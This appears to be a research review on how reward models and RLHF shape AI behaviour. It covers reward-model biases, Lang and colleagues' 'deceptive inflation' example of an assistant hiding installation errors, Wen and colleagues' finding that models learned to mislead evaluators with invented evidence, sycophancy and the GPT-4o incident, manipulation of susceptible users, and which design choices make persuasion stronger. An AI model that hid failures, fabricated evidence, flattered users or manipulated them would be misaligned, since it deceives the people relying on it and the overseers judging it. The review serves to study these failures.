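The test for length bias used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise right answer and a padded version of the same right answer. The wrong answers and the concise right ones averaged between 170 and 185 words, and the padded ones 477. A reward model with no length bias should rank the right answer above the wrong one equally often in both versions. The old model did no better than chance when the right answer was concise, but often chose it when it was padded. Several newer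 models scored long answers lower, so a concise wrong answer could beat a long right one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and had overcorrected. The common claim that reward models favour long answers is therefore out of date for some of the best ones.

The bias against hedging has been more persistent. The researchers began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five reward models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged.

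Leng and colleagues tested reward models by adding confidence ratings to answers, and Fein and colleagues later repeated the test with the labels "low", "medium" and "high". A good reward model would favour "high" on the questions it gets right and "low" on the others. The correlation between the favoured label and correctness was 0.35 for the best of the five reward models and almost zero for the old one.

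This bias was fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found a direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates hedged from direct answers, and removed it before the model calculated its score. Afterwards, the reward models favoured direct wording on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged wording on those they had ranked incorrectly. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

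According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalizing length can push a model towards expressing confidence or agreeing with the user, because reward models rely on several such features at once. Developers therefore need to test for several biases together. *BiasReducer* (2026) does this with a benchmark that has separate sets for length, assertiveness and five other superficial qualities. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also covers smaller cues, such as the exclamation mark in "Sure!".

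Fein and colleagues did not train language models on these reward models, so their results show what training would reward but not what a model would learn from it. Nearly all their tests had known right answers. It is harder to tell when a reward model has made a mistake on open questions, where preference scores matter most.

### When raters see only part of the work

Even careful, unbiased raters may reward the wrong behaviour if they can't see everything the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that reads web pages the user never sees. The user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down based on the answer alone.

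They analyse this with two quantities. For a given way of behaving $\pi$, $J(\pi)$ is its true average value, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ is its average value as a rater would estimate it from what she can see. Ordinary RLHF maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$. Let $\bar{E}^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates the result and $\bar{E}^-(\pi)$ the average amount by which she underestimates it. Then

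$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

The behaviour that looks best, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$, has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the behaviour that is best, $\pi^*$, assuming that neither is best on both measures. The difference $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is therefore larger for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$. Because this difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation deceptive inflation. They call the decrease in underestimation overjustification, because the model gives up real value to make a good impression.

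Their example of deceptive inflation is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log the rater reads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time. A working installation is worth 6 points, a failure with a visible error −4, a hidden failure −5, and no attempt 0. A success appears in the log whether or not the assistant hides errors. If the log shows nothing, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, so she values an empty log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

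| What the assistant does | True average value | Rater's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Does not try | 0 | −1 |
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Training on this rater's judgments teaches the assistant to hide errors, even though showing them is better. Showing errors would earn the higher rating only if she thought there was a hidden failure behind more than 80% of logs with no visible errors.

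A rater who is too suspicious causes the opposite problem. In another example from Lang and colleagues, the assistant installs software. A successful installation normally produces no message, but the assistant can turn on a long log that the rater would rather not read. If the rater assumes that no message means the assistant did nothing, training rewards the assistant for showing the log. A chatbot that pads a right answer with unnecessary justification may be doing something similar, though this is an analogy and not part of their proof.

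The theorem assumes that what the rater sees follows predictably from what happened, that she chooses consistently with her beliefs, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons. It covers only the best possible behaviour under each measure and does not estimate how large the harm will be. The gap would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the model tends to behave and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge.

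Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning algorithm a correct description of what the rater sees and believes. In three of four small simulations, this led to the best behaviour where ordinary RLHF had failed, although they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors because the ratings did not contain enough information to rule this out. Developers would struggle to apply this method because they rarely know what their raters believe.

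### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF produces unintended sophistry. They compared models before and after training on two tasks where they could check $R^*$ automatically.

The question-answering task came from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The model had to choose one of two answers to a question about the passage and argue for its choice. The programming task came from APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. Llama 2 7B did the reading task and DeepSeek-Coder 7B did the programming task. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024.

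For question answering, the researchers trained one version on a task-specific reward model, which imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments. They trained another on a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so $R^{\text{train}}$ recorded whether a program passed the two easiest tests in APPS. This score had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' judgments, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

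The evaluators were 35 experienced readers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) and 10 students who knew Python well. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. Readers could consult the passage, and programmers could run their own tests. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

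| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in evaluators' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that evaluators approved, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The abstract lists the increase in false approvals as "24.1%" for question answering and "18.3%" for programming, but these are percentage points (65.1 − 41.0 and 47.9 − 29.6). The relative increase for question answering is 59%.

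The evaluators did worse after RLHF despite putting in as much effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs after it (558 seconds, up from 540). The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three setups, so a few gullible people do not account for the result.

The evaluators' comments show that both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but before RLHF this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, the model produced plausible quotations and statistics, picked real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. In one case, it backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented figures, and the evaluator wrote that these statistics showed the answer was correct.

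After RLHF, wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on running tests instead of reading the code. The programs also had fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators look for first. One passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote, and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in APPS.

A method for detecting deception did hardly better than chance on the models from this experiment. The method uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In earlier research, the probe separated good from bad output almost perfectly (AUC 0.993) on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

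### Faults in the question-answering setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally meant to build on the experiment they examine in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). When they reran the code for the general reward model, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. They traced this to missing information.

During training, the reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, not the passage that the evaluators could read. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being right. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each passage. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check these shortened passages, it judged that 86% to 88% did not contain enough information to settle the question. A model in this position is like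 the one in the worked example that cannot find out which answer is right.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, because it can take in longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the new model but again withheld the full passage, accuracy hardly improved. It did not fall as the reward rose, however, so the new model or the new prompts must explain part of the difference from the original result.

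Wen and colleagues told their critics that they limited the information on purpose, since real evaluators often work with incomplete material too. This is a reasonable defence of using a reward model that is not given the passage, and the theory of Lang and colleagues explains why scores from such a model are dangerous. But the human judges in the earlier study that Wen and colleagues were imitating had other aids for checking an argument. It is also hard to see why a developer would withhold most of a text from the model that has to answer questions about it. The original paper mentions neither restriction and presents the training as a standard pipeline.

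Despite this criticism, it remains true that human evaluators with the passage in front of them approved many more wrong answers after the model had trained on a score that did not depend on whether answers were true. But the effect may not be this large in a normal, well-run training process. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they consider the risk plausible for future models.

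However, they did not repeat the human evaluation, and they did not retrain the programming model or the version with the task-specific reward. The corrected model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and these may have been more or less convincing than before. As the worked example shows, a model can become more accurate while its remaining mistakes become harder to spot. The faults were milder in programming. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

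As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same models directly on $R^*$, rewarding only correct choices and programs that passed every test. For programming, this training resembles reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Correctness rose, and false approvals rose much less than with $R^{\text{train}}$. The reading model's arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. These results support the view that the quality of the training score matters most.

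The short deadlines also limit what the experiment shows. A 5,000-token passage has roughly 3,800 words, which takes most people about a quarter of an hour to read. Readers with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument, and they would probably have caught more errors with more time. Many chatbot users spend three minutes or less on an answer, but an editor or a lawyer who checks every quotation spends longer. The experiment also tested only one size of model and one reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, so it doesn't show what larger models would do. They can earn more reward by being right, but they can also write better arguments when they are wrong.

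*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern on different tasks. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48% over the model before RLHF. Misleading language also increased. On a test of political neutrality, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, unverified claims by 4.2%, and paltering (misleading people with true statements) by 4.1%. These figures measure misleading language, not how many people were misled, so they are better evidence that RLHF can change how a model writes than that readers believe the result.

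## What training on user approval does to agreement and warmth

Developers also train models on the reactions of the people who use them. A user can click thumbs up or thumbs down, pick one of two answers, or come back the next day, and a developer can turn any of these into a reward. A hired rater is supposed to judge whether an answer is good, but a user who describes a quarrel with her sister has a stake in the answer and may click thumbs up because the chatbot took her side.

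Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A model should agree with a user who is right, so researchers can only tell whether approval rewards sycophancy if they know when the user was wrong.

### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) provided the first detailed evidence. It compared pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Other things being equal, people somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs. They also favoured truthful answers, so the two preferences conflicted whenever the user was mistaken.

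*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on three datasets and separated the cases where agreement was deserved. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user, and it matched human labels about 92% of the time. The figures below are the share of comparisons in which people chose the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they chose the one that agreed less, in percentage points.

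| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right, which counts against the idea that people just like flattery. But a model trained on many valid claims from users could still learn that agreement is rewarded, and then agree with invalid claims too.

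The largest number in the table comes from real users whose moral claims were wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) conjectures that training produces more sycophancy when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, because they share any misconceptions in their prompts. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this conjecture, but the overall preference for agreement is slightly stronger among Anthropic's crowdworkers. The datasets also differ in topics and instructions, and nobody has tested the conjecture directly.

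### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues also worked out when a weak preference like this turns into a stronger habit. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct her. Let $p$ be the probability that the model agrees before reinforcement learning. If training reaches the exact optimum of the RLHF objective given earlier, that probability changes by

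$$\frac{p\,(1-p)}{Z}\,\big(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

Here $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers, weighted by how likely the starting model was to give each one, and $m_{\text{correct}}$ is the same average over the correcting answers. As before, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. (Shapira and colleagues write $\beta$ for the inverse of this weight.) Dividing by $Z = p\,m_{\text{agree}} + (1-p)\,m_{\text{correct}}$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Training therefore makes the model more sycophantic on this prompt exactly when $m_{\text{agree}}$ is larger than $m_{\text{correct}}$.

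When the penalty is heavy enough to keep the model close to where it started, training increases agreement if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than other answers. With a lighter penalty, the highest-scoring answers count for more, which can reverse the effect on agreement.

Suppose raters compare each of ten equally likely agreeing answers with the same correction. Nine agree tactfully, and 55% of raters prefer each of them to the correction. The tenth is absurd flattery, and 99% of raters prefer the correction. If the correction scores 0, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the tactful answers about 0.2 points each and the absurd one −4.6. The agreeing answers average −0.28, so the average reward is higher for correcting than for agreeing. The table shows what happens to a model that agreed half the time before training.

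| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Share of answers that agree after training |
|---|---|
| 10 | 49.5% |
| 1 | 52.4% |
| 0.1 | 87% |

Strong training removes absurd flattery but leaves tactful flattery in place. The factor $p(1-p)$ somewhat limits the change in a model that already gives the correct answer high probability. A model that agreed only 1% of the time at the start would agree about 6% of the time after the same training with $\beta = 0.1$.

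Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then optimized for reward in another way, by having a model write several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Generating more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others.

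So preference training does not always make a model more sycophantic. On most of these prompts, the reward favored correction. The 30–40% figure also depends on answers that the experimenters instructed the model to give, some of which it might rarely give unprompted.

Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human ratings with written rules or AI judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that written grading instructions can also reward sycophancy. They asked Claude Opus to write instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on grades for each of 20 values, and again on grades for its opposite. Models trained on the values agreed inappropriately in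 39.9% of test cases and those trained on the opposites in 36.9%, compared with 37.9% for a neutral judge. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked the values most likely to show it. With 20 values picked at random, some differences went the other way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI described the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then, in more detail, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

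OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

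A model can start learning to flatter users without anyone deciding to reward flattery. As an invented example, suppose the primary reward gives a correction 1 point more than a flattering answer, while the thumbs reward gives the flattering answer 1.5 points more. If the thumbs reward counts at half weight, the correction scores 0.25 points higher overall. At full weight, the flattering answer scores 0.5 points higher.

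Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they had not been looking specifically for sycophancy. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, although its researchers had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and it decided to launch the model.

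The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, the same kinds of approval the new reward had trained the model to win.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good.

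The first post attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second presents its explanation only as an early assessment. Neither post gives results for each change separately, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs reward.

OpenAI also said it had seen memory, which lets ChatGPT use what it has learned about a user, make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since tested something similar on 14 models by placing a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The rise was only 2.4 points when a long conversation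 about mathematics and science came between the profile and the message. Real memories are patchier than these profiles, so the effect on actual users could be smaller.

### Advice that takes the user's side

A user who asks whether she treated a friend badly usually has no reference work to check the answer against. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

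One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, all of them posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. They also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

For ordinary requests for advice, Cheng and colleagues report that models endorsed the user's action 48% more than humans, who did so 39% of the time. This appears to mean 48 percentage points, since their chart labels each model with its difference from the human figure, and it would put the models at about 87%. The rates count only answers that took a clear side, which the median model did in only 885 of its 3,027 answers to ordinary requests.

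The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized that person's actions. In the third, participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either affirmed or criticized what they had done. The table shows how far the sycophantic replies moved average ratings on seven-point scales, compared with the critical ones.

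| Experiment | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people talked about their own lives, perhaps because they already had firm views of what happened. Willingness to repair is only a stated intention, but participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a letter to the other person. They apologized or admitted fault in 75% of letters after a critical reply and 50% after a sycophantic one.

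None of the experiments had a neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. The differences could therefore have arisen because flattery made people more stubborn, because criticism made them more contrite, or both. In the live chats, the researchers also heard only one side of each conflict, so they couldn't rule out that participants who grew more confident in their position were correct.

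Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the first and third experiments they were about 13% more willing to ask the same source again. They also had more trust in the sycophantic model's ability and integrity, and some called it "objective" or "fair". A developer who trained on these ratings would reward the version that made people less willing to apologize.

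Neither a warm, human-like tone nor a label saying who wrote the reply made a significant difference to people's judgments of the conflict. People said they trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

### Flattery that people notice

Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, found the opposite effect on trust. She gave 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Each person answered, had the chance to consult a chatbot, and then gave a final answer. Half had ordinary ChatGPT, and half had a version instructed to agree with everything they said, praise them and never correct them. Everyone had to use the chatbot for the first question but could ignore it for the other two.

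Of the 50 people given ordinary ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answer on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 given the sycophantic version. Self-reported trust rose in the first group and fell in the second.

Carro showed the correct answers to half of each group to test whether people disliked the flattery itself or only the errors it led to. In the sycophantic group, trust fell significantly among people who saw the correct answers (p = 0.0016) but not among those who didn't (p = 0.26). This suggests that the chance to check mattered, although Carro concludes that it made no difference. Comments from the people who didn't see the correct answers give her conclusion some support. Of the 16 who followed the chatbot throughout, 15 still described its answers as unreliable or inaccurate, and 12 said this was because it kept agreeing with them.

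Carro's study has other limitations. She excluded 70 of the original 170 participants, some because the sycophantic chatbot had given an accurate answer despite its instructions. That could happen in only one of the two groups, so the exclusions may have made the groups less comparable. She also acknowledges that the chatbot's agreement was highly exaggerated, and many participants recognized it as abnormal.

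The results of Carro and of Cheng and colleagues are compatible if people object to flattery when they notice it and when it stops them getting what they came for. A chatbot that repeats a user's own guess about when Napoleon died is useless to her, because she wanted a fact she didn't have. But someone who asks whether he was unfair to his brother may hope to hear that he wasn't, and he has no correct answer to check the chatbot against. Carro's participants could also have had a helpful chatbot instead, while the alternative in the other experiments was one that told people they had behaved badly.

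If this explanation is right, training on user approval should remove flattery as crude as Carro's but leave subtler flattery, like the ten agreeing answers in the example. Nobody has tested this by varying how obvious the flattery is while keeping the question the same.

### Training a model to be warm

Many developers want their models to sound friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training for friendliness also changes what models say. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings, while keeping the facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models to imitate the rewritten replies. The training used no user ratings, so any loss of accuracy would have to come from learning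 the style.

The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, which is less than the "10 to 30" in the paper's abstract but large relative to the original error rates of 4% to 35%.

The difference between warm and original models grew when the message was more personal, reaching 11.9 points when the user said she was sad and 11 points when she stated a false belief. In one example, a user says she is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects her, while the warm one says it is sorry she feels this way and agrees that the Earth is flat.

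Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. These models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. The warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception among the smallest, so the training had not simply erased their knowledge. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the change. Using the system prompt to instruct models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

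Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models pick up the link between warmth and inaccuracy from human writing, where people often soften or withhold the truth to be kind. They don't claim that every way of making a model warm would make it less accurate, and they propose training on examples of people who disagree warmly, such as skilled therapists.

It is less clear whether training on user approval makes models warmer. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues that varied tone, a warm style did not significantly raise ratings of quality or willingness to return, whereas agreement raised both. Warmth may affect whether users believe a model more than whether they approve of it. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues described earlier, people agreed more often with a chatbot's wrong answers when it sounded warm. A warm model could therefore do harm both by making more mistakes and by making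 users more likely to accept them.

### Training to win customers, votes and followers

Companies, campaigns and influencers can also tune a model to an audience's reactions, and they compete with others who do the same. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou simulated three such contests and compared models before and after training them to succeed.

| Contest | Gain | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
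| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models behaved this way even when instructed to stay truthful. The figure for social media means that disinformation nearly tripled, but this is a relative increase, so it could describe a rise from 1% of posts to 2.9% or from 20% to 58%.

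The audiences were simulated, so the gains may not carry over to real people. Real customers return faulty goods and read reviews, and real voters hear from opponents and journalists. Simulated audiences may also respond to claims that people would ignore. The experiment is better evidence that a model will learn to deceive when its audience rewards deception than that real audiences reward it this much.

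Williams and colleagues (2024) also used simulated users, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their models learned to single out users who were susceptible to manipulation. The formula from Shapira and colleagues helps explain how this is possible, because it applies to each prompt separately. If a user's messages reveal that she rewards flattery, training can make the model flatter her while still correcting everyone else.

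If training made a model much more likely to agree with only a few users, its average rate of agreement would barely change. Suppose a model agrees with false beliefs 10% of the time, and training raises this to 90% for one user in twenty but doesn't change it for the others. The overall rate goes from 10% to 14%.

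## Which design choices make a model more persuasive

El and Zou trained their models on simulated audiences. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tried to make models more persuasive to real people and measured how much each design choice added. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran three studies, in which 19 models argued for 707 political positions in more than 91,000 conversations. The studies had 76,977 participants in total, but some people joined more than one study, and account records show 42,357 different people.

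The researchers randomly assigned participants to a model, a prompt and, in many cases, a version of the model with extra training or with information about the participant, so clear differences between these groups come from what the groups received. The evidence on model size and the number of facts in a conversation is weaker because both vary with other factors that the researchers did not control. For comparison with the changes in the table, the average effect across all conditions was 9.4 points on the 0–100 scale.

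| Design choice | Change in persuasive effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in training | +1.59 points | Trend across models |
| A reward model picks the replies of an open model | +2.32 | Randomized |
| A reward model picks the replies of a commercial model | +0.63 | Randomized |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | Randomized |
| Information about the user | +0.43 | Randomized |
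| A prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | Randomized |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | Randomized, but the versions differ in unknown ways |
| One more factual claim in the conversation | +0.30 | Trend across prompts |

### Model size

Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model on text. For open models, which anyone can download and train further, their figures work out at six operations per parameter for every token of training text. They then fitted a straight line to the persuasive effects of 17 models:

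$$\text{effect} = a + 1.59\,\log_{10} C$$

$C$ is the amount of computation and $a$ is a constant. Ten times as much computation adds 1.59 points, with a 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.13. Doubling it adds only about half a point.

Large models usually have better post-training as well, which could explain part of this trend. To remove that difference, the researchers gave a range of open models the same training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. The trend among these models was slightly steeper, at 1.83 points per tenfold increase in computation. The smallest, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, moved opinion by 1.2 points. Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 5,000 times as much computation, moved it by 8.7. However, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters moved opinion more than one with 72 billion (7.4 points against 6.3).

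These models had the same post-training but differed in more than size. The small ones were all Alibaba's Qwen models, while the largest were Meta's Llama models, which were trained on several times as much text. Differences like these may account for part of the trend.

Commercial models showed no reliable trend. The estimate was 0.32 points per tenfold increase in computation, with a plausible range of −1.18 to 1.85. The models' sizes are also outside estimates, because the developers do not publish them. By those estimates, xAI's Grok-3 took about 12 times as much computation to train as GPT-4o, yet it moved opinion by 9.05 points, compared with 11.76 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

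### Training a model to persuade

The researchers tried two kinds of training on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study. The estimated gain in persuasiveness was only 0.26 points (95% interval −0.17 to 0.69), so a large benefit is unlikely.

The second method used a reward model that predicted persuasion instead of raters' preferences. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which they had recorded the person's final opinion. The model could then estimate, at any point in a conversation, how persuaded the person would be by the end.

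During a new conversation, the model doing the talking wrote 12 possible replies at every turn (20 in the third study). The reward model scored each one, and the participant saw only the reply with the highest score:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_k\}} \hat{r}(h, y)$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $y_1$ to $y_k$ are the possible replies, and $\hat{r}$ is the predicted outcome. Unlike RLHF, this method never changes the model that writes the replies.

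Choosing the best of several replies helps only if their scores differ. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 12 replies is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. The predicted gain per turn is therefore 1.63 points if the standard deviation is one point, but only 0.33 points if it is 0.2. Generating 20 replies instead of 12 adds little, because the best of 20 is on average only 1.87 standard deviations above the mean.

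Using a reward model to choose among candidate replies worked much better on open models than on commercial ones. For commercial models, it made no difference in the second study (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that developers' own post-training makes replies more alike, which gives the reward model less variety to choose from. They also think the method could be improved, because their version chose only among replies written under the same prompt.

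The small Llama model gained the most. Its effect rose from 5.93 to 8.97 points, the 51% increase mentioned in the paper's abstract. In the same study, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 8.55 points. Hackenburg concludes in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that fine-tuning can make very small, widely available models as persuasive as massive proprietary ones.

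The experiment supports only part of this conclusion. Fine-tuning the small model on persuasive conversations raised its effect to only 6.72 points. It matched GPT-4o only when a reward model, a specially trained version of GPT-4o, chose its replies. Running the whole system on a laptop would require a much smaller reward model, and the study did not test whether a small one predicts opinions well enough.

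### Information about the user

Many fears about AI persuasion concern arguments tailored to one person. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of tailoring arguments. In the first study, they gave the model each participant's initial rating and written reasons for that rating in its prompt. Later they used this information in fine-tuning and in the reward model, along with nine other details, including age, gender, education, political party and trust in AI.

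Personalization added an average of 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points. No single personalization method added more than one point.

The comparison measures the value of knowing about someone in advance. A model without this information could still adapt to what the participant wrote during the chat. If she said she opposed a new railway because of the noise, either version could talk about noise. The 8.5 points therefore include the benefit of adapting during the conversation. The study also did not test the kind of information a company has from months of someone's private chats, which reveal far more about her than a short questionnaire does.

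### Prompts and claim density

The simplest design choice is the wording of the prompt. The researchers assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The basic one told the model only to be as persuasive as possible, and the others described particular strategies. The table shows how each strategy compared with the basic prompt and how many factual claims the models made in the third study.

| Strategy in the prompt | Change in effect, all studies | Change in effect, third study | Claims per conversation, third study |
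|---|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Use any of the strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Say that other people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Appeal to the listener's moral values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |
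| Basic prompt | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |

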